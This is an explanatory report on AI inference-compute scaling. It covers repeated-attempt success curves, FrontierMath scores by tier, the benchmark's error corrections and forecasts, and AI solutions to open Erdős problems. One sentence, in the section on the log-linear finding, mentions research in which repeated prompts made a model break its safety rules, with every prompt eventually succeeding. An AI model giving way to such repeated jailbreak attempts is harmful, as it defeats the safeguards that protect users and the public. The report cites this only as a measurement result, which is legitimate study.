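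A crude model in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) shows how success rates can get so low. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A whole attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or once in 1,024 attempts. The number of attempts that gives an even chance of at least one success is

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 1/1,024) ≈ 709

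Each additional step doubles this number, so difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a benchmark has the same number of problems of each length, their success rates are spread evenly over powers of two, which again produces the straight line.

The number of attempts is extremely sensitive to how good the model is at a single step:

| Success per step | Attempts for an even chance, 10 steps | Attempts for an even chance, 20 steps |
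|---|---|---|
| 50% | 709 | about 727,000 |
| 60% | 114 | about 19,000 |
| 70.7% | 22 | 709 |
| 90% | 2 | 5 |

A somewhat better model can therefore replace a very large number of attempts by a weaker one. Checking each step separately can do the same. If each step has a 50% success rate, it takes two tries on average, so ten steps take about 20 tries at single steps instead of 1,024 tries at the whole problem. Without such checks, the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of steps, because nobody can tell which steps were right until the whole solution is finished. A proof checker helps only if someone has already divided the proof into the right pieces.

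### Where the log-linear finding came from

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. The small model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of a sample from MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, on one attempt and 57% within 10,000. The share of problems solved often rose almost log-linearly over several orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues fitted the formula

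pass@N ≈ exp(a × N^b)

where a and b are constants for each model and set of problems. The fit was good for most tasks but noticeably worse for formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. On a set of competitive programming problems, none of the Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained too little code.

The smooth curve is surprising, because on any single problem the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on 128 MATH problems and attributed the slower overall improvement to a small fraction of problems with extremely low success rates. They proved that, for large numbers of attempts, the share of unsolved problems follows a power law if, and essentially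 only if, the distribution of success rates has a power-law tail near zero. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts would halve that share. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had earlier derived a similar power law from a model based on memorisation.

The explanation also accounts for an exception. When other researchers repeatedly tried to make AI models break their safety rules, their failure rate against one model fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had worked on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the decline.

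Straight lines and power laws therefore depend on the mix of problems as much as on the model. In *MATH-Beyond* (2025), 21 models attempted a set of hard mathematics problems up to 1,024 times, and nearly all the curves were log-linear with first signs of a plateau. The gain from each extra 64 attempts also shrank, but it would shrink even without a plateau, because going from 64 attempts to 128 doubles the number, while going from 960 to 1,024 increases it by only 7%.

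A high pass@N is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the MATH sample within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. When one answer was chosen without the key, by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller gap for two newer open models, one of them tested at three levels of reasoning effort, on 186 competition problems. Pass@80 was between 73% and 95%, and accuracy was 8 to 16 points lower when an answer was chosen without the key.

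### Reading a chart with a logarithmic cost axis

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it published a chart showing accuracy on a mathematics competition rising steadily with inference compute. Toby Ord points out in an essay for Forethought that the compute axis was logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart means that each additional percentage point of accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so the chart makes slow growth look better than it is. Charts of progress in computer chips usually put the results on the logarithmic axis instead, which makes exponential progress look merely steady.

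Ord calls an exponential rise in compute the "characteristic signature of brute force", though he adds that refined methods can also need exponentially more compute. The curves that Brown and colleagues obtained by simple repetition also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis, so readers couldn't tell how much better o1 was than an older model trying repeatedly. Ord guessed that o1 was better, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

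He suggests judging a new model by what it does to the whole curve. It can shift the curve to the left by reaching the same scores at a fraction of the cost, steepen it by gaining more from each multiplication of compute, or raise the ceiling at which it levels off. Suppose a model solves 20% of a benchmark on one attempt and gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in attempts:

| Model | Attempts to reach 50% | Attempts to reach 80% |
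|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Curve shifted by a factor of ten | 100 | 100,000 |
| Slope doubled | 32 | 1,000 |

If the original curve levelled off at 60%, shifting it would never get the model to 80%, because the curve would need a higher ceiling. Ord's example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning in board games, which halves the exponent and so doubles the slope on this kind of chart. He also cites a METR comparison on machine-learning research tasks, in which human experts gained much more from extra time than any of the AI models did.

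Ord is right that a shift is the least impressive of these, but repeated shifts can still produce steady progress. He estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. For the model in the table, that would add 6 points a year at a constant budget. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in cost would take about five years to disappear, which is why he thought many people had read too much into o3's expensive results on visual puzzles.

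Brown and colleagues found that models of different sizes from the same family had curves with about the same slope, so in those families a larger model mainly shifted the curve. The step model predicts a greater improvement, because raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70.7% halves the exponent, as alpha-beta pruning does. A 20-step problem then becomes as easy as a 10-step one was. Either the larger models did not improve in this way, or real problems don't break down into steps of similar difficulty.

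### Epoch AI's repeated attempts at FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is unlikely to guess one even in many attempts. In October 2025 Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the benchmark's first three difficulty tiers. It also had 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web.

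| Attempts | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each doubling added about one percentage point less than the one before, whereas on a log-linear curve every doubling would add the same amount. Epoch AI extended this pattern of shrinking gains and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. The results don't fit a simple power law either, because each doubling would then reduce the number of unsolved problems by the same fraction, but the first reduced it by 8% and the last by only 2.5%.

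Epoch AI then picked ten random problems that no model had solved and had GPT-5 try each one 100 more times. It solved none of them. This rules out there being many problems that GPT-5 could solve with just a few more attempts. If its average success rate on these ten had been above about 0.3%, it would very probably have succeeded at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The test could easily have missed problems that GPT-5 can sometimes solve. If the success rate on each of the ten had been one in 1,024, as in the ten-step problem, there would still have been a 38% chance of seeing no success. Epoch AI says it would count a problem with that success rate as within reach.

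To see what other models added, Epoch AI pooled all 127 runs it had, including older and less systematic ones. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Models from different developers mostly solved the same problems. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model did, probably because it could look up obscure results. Running GPT-5 32 times added only one such problem.

Epoch AI's overall ceiling of just under 70% is partly guesswork. Epoch AI started from the 57%, added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and added another 6 for all the other models, assuming that they would gain as much from further runs as ChatGPT Agent. It also assumed that these gains would not overlap, which raises the ceiling. If up to 10% of the problems contain errors, about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of the models' reach.

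There are other reasons for caution. A software bug made GPT-5 run at medium rather than high reasoning effort, though Epoch AI doubts this changed the conclusion. A curve that flattens over 32 attempts could keep rising very slowly without limit. The ceiling applies only to the models of October 2025, since newer ones have scored far higher on FrontierMath.

The experiment helps forecasters interpret later scores. Before the experiment, Epoch AI had projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. A model could get most of the way to 70% by reliably solving the problems that some model had already solved once. Solving problems that no model had solved would be stronger evidence of new ability.

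### One long attempt or many short ones

Epoch AI gave each attempt up to a million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An alternative is to give a model more tokens in a single attempt, so it can build on what it has already tried. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Their mathematics experiment used six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 12 public FrontierMath problems.

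Each model ran ten times on each problem, with up to 10 million tokens per run. It could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. The gain was similar with feedback (11.9 points) and without it (11.4 points), but it varied greatly between models.

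The two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. The results show signs of all three kinds of progress Ord describes: newer models tended to start solving problems at smaller budgets, gain more from each tenfold increase in budget, and reach higher final scores. The evidence is strongest for final scores, which were higher for the newer model in 14 of the 15 possible pairs. The newer model gained more per tenfold increase in 12 of the 15 pairs. If release date made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

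McFadyen and colleagues also separated whether a model could solve a problem at all from how consistently it did so. They counted a problem as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. For a problem of average difficulty, the estimated chance that it was within reach rose by 63 percentage points between the oldest and the newest model. The share of successful runs on problems within reach rose by 61 percentage points. The number of tokens per solution didn't clearly fall, so newer models did better mainly because they could solve more problems and solved them more reliably.

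These results suggest that a score at one small budget can understate progress, and by more as models improve. They also mean that a ceiling measured for one model poorly predicts the next model's ceiling. However, the mathematics sample has only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 percentage points, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

The study also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. With a total budget of 10 million tokens, the average success rate was 62.5% for one long run and 65.3% for at least one success in ten short runs. Splitting the budget gave better average results only from about 9 million tokens, and for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 it gave worse results even at the maximum budget. Repeated short attempts can therefore underestimate what a newer model could do with the same compute in one long run.

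Longer runs don't help indefinitely either, at least with these instructions and tools. Among runs without feedback, 94% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 6% used all their tokens.

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, suggest why models differ. They divide solving a problem into discovering a workable strategy and executing it as a complete proof. If execution is quick, continuing an attempt is no better than starting again, and the simple formula for repeated attempts applies. If execution takes a long time, short attempts can fail even after the model has found the right idea.

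Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of finding the strategy in each block of compute, and that writing the proof takes the rest of that block and all of the next. Eight attempts of one block would never succeed. Four attempts of two blocks would succeed 34% of the time, and one attempt of eight blocks would succeed 52% of the time. Someone who saw only the one-block attempts would conclude that the problem was impossible for this model.

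Hasan and colleagues tested the idea on 57 olympiad-level proof problems, with blocks of 200,000 tokens. To measure execution separately, they gave each model a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then completed 162 of 171 runs within one block and 168 within eight, so it gained little from the extra blocks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 runs within one block and 153 within eight. As expected, the simple formula predicted GPT-5.5's unaided results well. For Claude Opus 4.8, the formula was typically off by about 7 solved runs out of 171, and including execution time reduced that error to about 3.

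An AI model graded the proofs, but a panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists agreed with its grades on 48 of the 50 they checked. The result supports testing models with both long and repeated attempts, because two models with the same success rate when given little compute can have quite different success rates when given more.

### How fast the cost rises with human difficulty

The number of tokens a model uses on a problem may be far from the number it needs. In *GIM* (2026), which covers several kinds of reasoning, tokens per question rise roughly exponentially with a difficulty rating based on the models' own results. But on hard mathematics problems in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), some models stopped sooner as difficulty increased. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 102,000 tokens in failed attempts at the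 easiest level and only 74,000 at the hardest. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the same pattern in puzzles, where three older models reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, then for less time once the puzzles became too hard.

A fairer measure includes the tokens used in failed attempts. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, divided all the tokens a model used on a problem by its number of correct answers. Project Euler is a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming, and it records how soon after publication people solve each one. Holmes and Schmitt measured a problem's human difficulty by the average time of its five fastest solvers.

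They wanted to test a hypothesis from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested in 2025 that as proofs get longer, the time AI systems need to find them grows much faster than the time human mathematicians need. Holmes and Schmitt fitted

machine effort = a × (human time)^b

where b above 1 would support Gowers. It was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations, including the strongest. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long cost the model only about 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. The five exceptions were all models working within more elaborate problem-solving software, most of them with very uncertain estimates.

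This is evidence against a steep difficulty curve on problems the models can already solve, but we can infer little from it about the rest. Holmes and Schmitt included only problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts, so even counting failures, a correct answer took at most twice as much compute as an attempt. When they lowered the threshold to a quarter, GPT-5.4's exponent rose from 0.64 to 0.75, as one would expect if the compute needed rises faster on harder problems.

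In the same data, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the time humans needed, as in Ord's half-life model. If this continued beyond the problems tested, a model with a 50% success rate on three-hour problems would need on average two attempts per correct answer on those problems, four on six-hour problems and 1,024 on 30-hour problems. The compute needed would rise slowly up to about the length where the model succeeds half the time, then very rapidly.

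A better model moves that point. Holmes and Schmitt estimate that the 50% horizon on Project Euler was doubling about every 75 days up to April 2026. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a little over eight months, and the 30-hour problem would need two attempts instead of 1,024. The number of attempts a fixed model needs can therefore grow exponentially as problems get harder, even while new models improve rapidly. This calculation extrapolates both the horizon trend and the attempt counts well beyond the data. It also may not apply to research-level proofs, because Project Euler problems have a single numerical answer.

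The compute a model needs can vary widely even among problems it solves. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote computer-checkable proofs for problems from a university mathematics competition, at a total cost of about $1,760. The first five problems took a small fraction of the 1.9 billion tokens used, and the other five took most of them. Average compute per problem would therefore be a poor guide to how much the next problem will need.

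The difficulty curve is almost impossible to measure for problems that a model has never solved. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to predict the results of 10,000 attempts from a few hundred or fewer, but its tests could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000. If a model fails 10,000 times, its true success rate could be one in 50,000 or zero. Detecting a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts, so measuring how hard a problem is takes about as much compute as solving it.

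## Did newer models solve the mathematics that older models could not?

Running one model many times can show which problems it sometimes solves, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the next model will solve the problems that this one never does. The FrontierMath benchmark provides the best public record of this. The best scores rose from under 2% in November 2024 to almost 100% on the hardest part of the benchmark in September 2026, so newer models clearly solved mathematics that older ones couldn't. How much more they solved is less clear, because Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in June 2026.

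### How FrontierMath works

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped to create it, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists typically need hours or days to solve a problem. A script compares the model's answer with the stored one, and reviewers checked that a guess would have less than a 1% chance of being right. The script does not check the reasoning, so a model gets full credit for a correct answer however it found it.

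Expert reviewers also rated the problems' difficulty. Tier 1 is roughly comparable to hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions an early doctoral student might work on, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025. The problem writers for that tier, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer.

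OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to it that no other developer has. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. If this access had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should do worse on the held-out problems than on the ones OpenAI had.

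### The scores by tier

At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. When Tier 4 came out, the best score on it was about 5%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 6.3% soon afterwards, while most leading models scored zero, according to AI World.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six leading models | under 2% | | Original |
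| Mid-2025 | o4-mini | | 6% | Original |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | about 75% | Corrected |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Corrected |
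| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% | Corrected |

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* attributes the model's October records to its background knowledge and precise calculation on short-answer problems. Some scores are slightly too low for technical reasons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 attempts were marked wrong because its connection kept failing.

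The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 correct answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, or 36 correct answers, although 量子位 lists 90.2%, which would be 37. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds its model's result to 98% and describes the tier as saturated. Epoch AI agreed in September, after Astra solved the one Tier 4 problem that no earlier AI had solved. Every problem has now been solved by at least one model, though no single run in the table solved them all.

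### Errors that looked like difficulty

Besiroglu and colleagues had asked for second reviews of a random sample of problems and found errors in about 5% of them. Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems in the original benchmark had errors. By October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

OpenAI then found more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 of these problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

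The question in one public sample problem contained a mistake. Several models correctly answered it as printed, but their answer didn't match the key. On a private Tier 4 problem, the grading program rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models.

In a table of scores, a problem with a wrong answer key looks exactly like one that is too hard for every model. Suppose a third of a benchmark's problems are impossible to get right for this reason. The observed score is then

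observed score = ⅔ × share of sound problems solved

A model that solves 30% of the sound problems scores 20%, one that solves 60% scores 40%, and a perfect one scores 67%. More compute would raise the score to 67% but no further. A forecaster who didn't know that the remaining third of the problems contained errors might conclude that they were extremely difficult.

The ceiling of just under 70% that Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 may have had much more to do with errors in the problems than with the difficulty of the mathematics. No model had then solved 125 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If errors made a third of the 290 impossible to get right, the flawed problems would make up 97 of the 125, and about eight of the ten unsolved problems that GPT-5 kept failing.

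That calculation is an upper estimate, because models could sometimes get a faulty problem right. The comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 forum post, give an example. The first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense, but the problem's author had heard that models gave approximately correct answers, apparently because they interpreted the formula as he had intended. The post's writer, a former IMO medallist, spotted the mistake in five minutes. The problem had been public for four months and apparently nobody had reported it, which suggests that few people examine even the published problems closely.

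### New abilities or better reliability?

On the original Tier 4, newer models more reliably solved problems that some model had already solved, and they also solved a few that no earlier model had. Epoch AI had distinguished between these two kinds of improvement.

The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, and the GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

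| Model | Solved in one run | Already solved by some model | Never solved before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 17 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, beating the previous record of nine, and its 15 included four that no AI had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved only three more than that, and just one of its solutions was to a problem AI hadn't already solved. Ten further runs of GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved one more such problem, bringing the total that AI had solved at least once to 20 of the 48.

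By September 2026, AI had solved all 41 problems in the corrected set. At least 21 of those solutions must have come after GPT-5.4. Epoch AI had corrected 12 Tier 4 problems, and some of the 21 may have become solvable only because of those corrections. But even if all 12 were among the 21, at least nine were unchanged problems that no model had solved before. This is the strongest evidence in the record that newer models gained new abilities.

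The scores support the same conclusion. Epoch AI found errors in 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, so at least 29 in the private set were sound. GPT-5.4 Pro got credit for 18 problems, so it solved at most 62% of the sound ones. Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the corrected set, and GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of it.

For Tiers 1 to 3, the same comparison gives no clear result. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was below the 57% that earlier models had collectively solved by October 2025, so its gain could have come entirely from solving the same problems more reliably. Claude Fable 5's 87% is about 248 of 285 private problems, at least 83 more than those earlier models had solved. But Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems, more than enough to account for the 83 additional solutions. If models never got credit on faulty problems, GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved between 84% and 90% of the sound ones, and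 the whole rise from 50% to 87% would come from the corrections.

That is unlikely, since models did get some credit on faulty problems and Claude Fable 5 was much better on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across all models and left their ranking similar, which is consistent with the errors having lowered every model's score. A trend line that combines scores from before and after the corrections will overstate AI progress, because some of the increase comes from the corrections.

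### Did the projection of 70% come true?

Epoch AI had projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 for the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original problems, and on 12 June Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected ones.

The projection was too cautious when judged by the corrected result, which is the fairer test of what AI could do. It was still partly wrong about the original benchmark. If about a third of the original problems really had fatal errors, 70% was close to the highest possible score, and no trend fitted to the early scores could have shown that limit. In May 2026 a critic could reasonably have cited the 50% result as a sign that the remaining problems were much harder, but that argument was much weaker a month later.

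Other forecasters also expected scores that were too low. In May 2026, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave a 4% chance that the best Tier 4 score would reach 90% by the end of the year, and a 57% chance that it would be between 60% and 80% (Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*). The rules allowed for a corrected problem set of comparable difficulty, so traders who considered only AI progress may have overlooked how much the corrections would raise the score.

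Mathematicians had been even more cautious. Terence Tao expected AI to take several years to solve the Tier 3 problems, and Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles, thought some problems might take 50 years. Epoch AI once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades. Within 14 months, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem that remained after the corrections.

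### Did the tiers predict which problems would fall first?

At first, the higher tiers were harder on average. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that models had solved a larger share of the lower tiers, and Claude Fable 5 was the first model in the table to do better on Tier 4 than on Tiers 1 to 3. But the gap closed much faster than a simple S-curve would predict. Under that curve, if each tier had a fixed difficulty, a model's odds of success on Tiers 1 to 3 would always be the same multiple of its odds on Tier 4.

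| Model | Odds on Tiers 1 to 3 ÷ odds on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (corrected problems) | 0.9 |

If the ratio had stayed at 3.7, Claude Fable 5's 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 would have corresponded to 64% on Tier 4, but it scored 88% there. Errors probably explain much of the narrowing on the original problems, because they create a hidden ceiling that limits the higher of two scores first. They explain the last row less easily, unless more undetected errors remain in Tiers 1 to 3 than in Tier 4. Each ratio is also uncertain. For example, Deep Think's 10% on Tier 4 was only five problems.

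Problems within Tier 4 also varied in difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 in each of two runs, but only four were the same. Counting both runs, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy together solved all eight problems that earlier models had solved and only one other. Many of the same problems were therefore easy for different companies' models, even though human experts had put all of them in the hardest tier.

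OpenAI's models did better on the held-out problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of them and 18% of the problems OpenAI had access to, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% and 25%. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out problems, solving 42% against 52%, but Epoch AI found neither of this model's differences statistically significant. Claude Fable 5's score of 88% is further reassurance, because Anthropic never had the access OpenAI did.

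The ratings were imprecise partly because a model may reach the answer by a different route from a person's. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote two Tier 4 problems that models solved using numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Tier 4 problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The first three Tier 4 solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't adequately justified. A problem that requires weeks of original research from a human can require much less work from a model that recognises a pattern in the numbers.

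The same habit made other problems harder for AI. One was still unsolved in January 2026, and the mathematician who wrote it thought models failed because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had tried to prove it in his own research and found that the truth was more subtle. The last Tier 4 problem that AI solved was another of Pantone's, and he said that this time the AI's solution was quite close to his own.

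In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems, including more than 28% of Tier 3. Yet *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* said that its writer knew of no recent IMO problem that the model could solve. He suspected that some problems in every tier needed few new ideas, because creative problems with a single number as the answer are surprisingly hard to write. If so, a rise from 30% to 60% might mean that models had become far better at mathematics, or only that they had solved the rest of the routine problems.

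Models eventually solved all of Tier 4, which suggests they weren't limited to the routine problems. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he proposed a harder version, and it solved that too. But the format leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as writing proofs that convince others. The number theorist Ken Ono was generally positive about a solution to his problem but found its written explanation not fully rigorous.

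### More compute or better models?

How a test is run can affect the score as much as which model is tested. Epoch AI's test of o3-mini gave 11%, about a third of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI used a different subset of problems and, according to FrontierMath's lead mathematician Elliot Glazer, far more reasoning time than the public had access to. Mixing Epoch AI's results with OpenAI's would make ability appear to rise or fall sharply.

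Some comparisons test the same model with more compute. Giving GPT-5 ten times as many tokens raised its score on Tiers 1 to 3 from 25% to 29%. It had run out of tokens on only 3% of problems before, so part of this small gain may be chance. GPT-5.4 Pro, a setting that uses more compute, scored 38% on Tier 4 in a single run, in which it submitted one answer per problem. Ordinary GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting also reached 38%, but that was its pass@10, which counts every problem solved at least once in ten runs.

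Better ways of organising the work can help more. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents on research problems, scored 48% on the original Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on its own, according to AgentWiki. The co-mathematician's score equals 23 problems, three more than all AI systems together had solved when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4. A system of agents normally uses much more inference compute than a single model, so the 29-point gap reflects both the organisation and the extra compute.

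Inference compute alone can't explain the gains of 2026. Since November 2025, Epoch AI's standard test has allowed a million tokens per problem. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 under this test in early 2026. Even if 40% of the problems had been flawed and impossible to get right, Opus 4.5 would have solved less than 17% of the rest. Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later. Its token allowance was no larger, though it may have used more of the allowance and more computation per token.

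The rest of the gain came from some mixture of more training compute, better training methods and better data, but public information doesn't show the proportions. Costa's audit found no training-compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026, so we can't calculate how much effective compute each extra Tier 4 problem took. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI published the figure itself and may not have used Epoch AI's token limit.

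Epoch AI's benchmark pages don't give the cost of a run either. Given the token limit, testing a model on all 41 private Tier 4 problems would cost roughly $2,050 at most, at an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, does set a budget of $300 for each of 68 unsolved problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history, so any such figure soon goes out of date.

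## How far does AI get on open mathematical problems, and at what cost?

The mathematicians who wrote the problems in FrontierMath's four tiers already knew the answers. An open problem has no known solution, so a model can't have memorised the answer, and solving it adds to mathematics. During 2026, AI systems solved several open problems that mathematicians had studied for decades. In the most careful test, GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 problems with a budget of $300 per problem, a lower success rate than the announcements might suggest. But within two months, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from a newer model that OpenAI had not released.

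### Why announced solutions don't give a success rate

Many of the open problems that AI has solved come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems at the start of September, of which 652 were unsolved.

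The unit distance problem was the first famous open problem that AI solved. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about this number. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and within days mathematicians were using related techniques on other problems.

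OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August. An internal version of Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems in areas from sphere packing to quantum complexity. Three of the problems it solved were Erdős problems.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from announcements like these. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most such evidence has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom list his reasons. Developers announce successes but not failures, so the number of problems they tried is unknown. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much compute they used. Skilled mathematicians may have guided the model with unpublished prompts. Parts of a solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore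 in the model's training data.

OpenAI says the tokens needed to find all ten of the August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, or about $200 per solution. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it spent money on without solving. Each solution cost about $200 if the model solved every problem it tried, but $10,000 if it tried 500 problems at $200 each, for a total of $100,000. OpenAI's estimate also leaves out the work of turning the arguments into manuscripts, which humans did with the model's help, and of translating them into Lean.

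Erdős problems also vary enormously in difficulty, so the number that AI has solved means little unless you know which ones. Bloom has criticised their use as a benchmark for this reason. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure and forgotten, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance problem and two of the problems OpenAI solved in August, all of which were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

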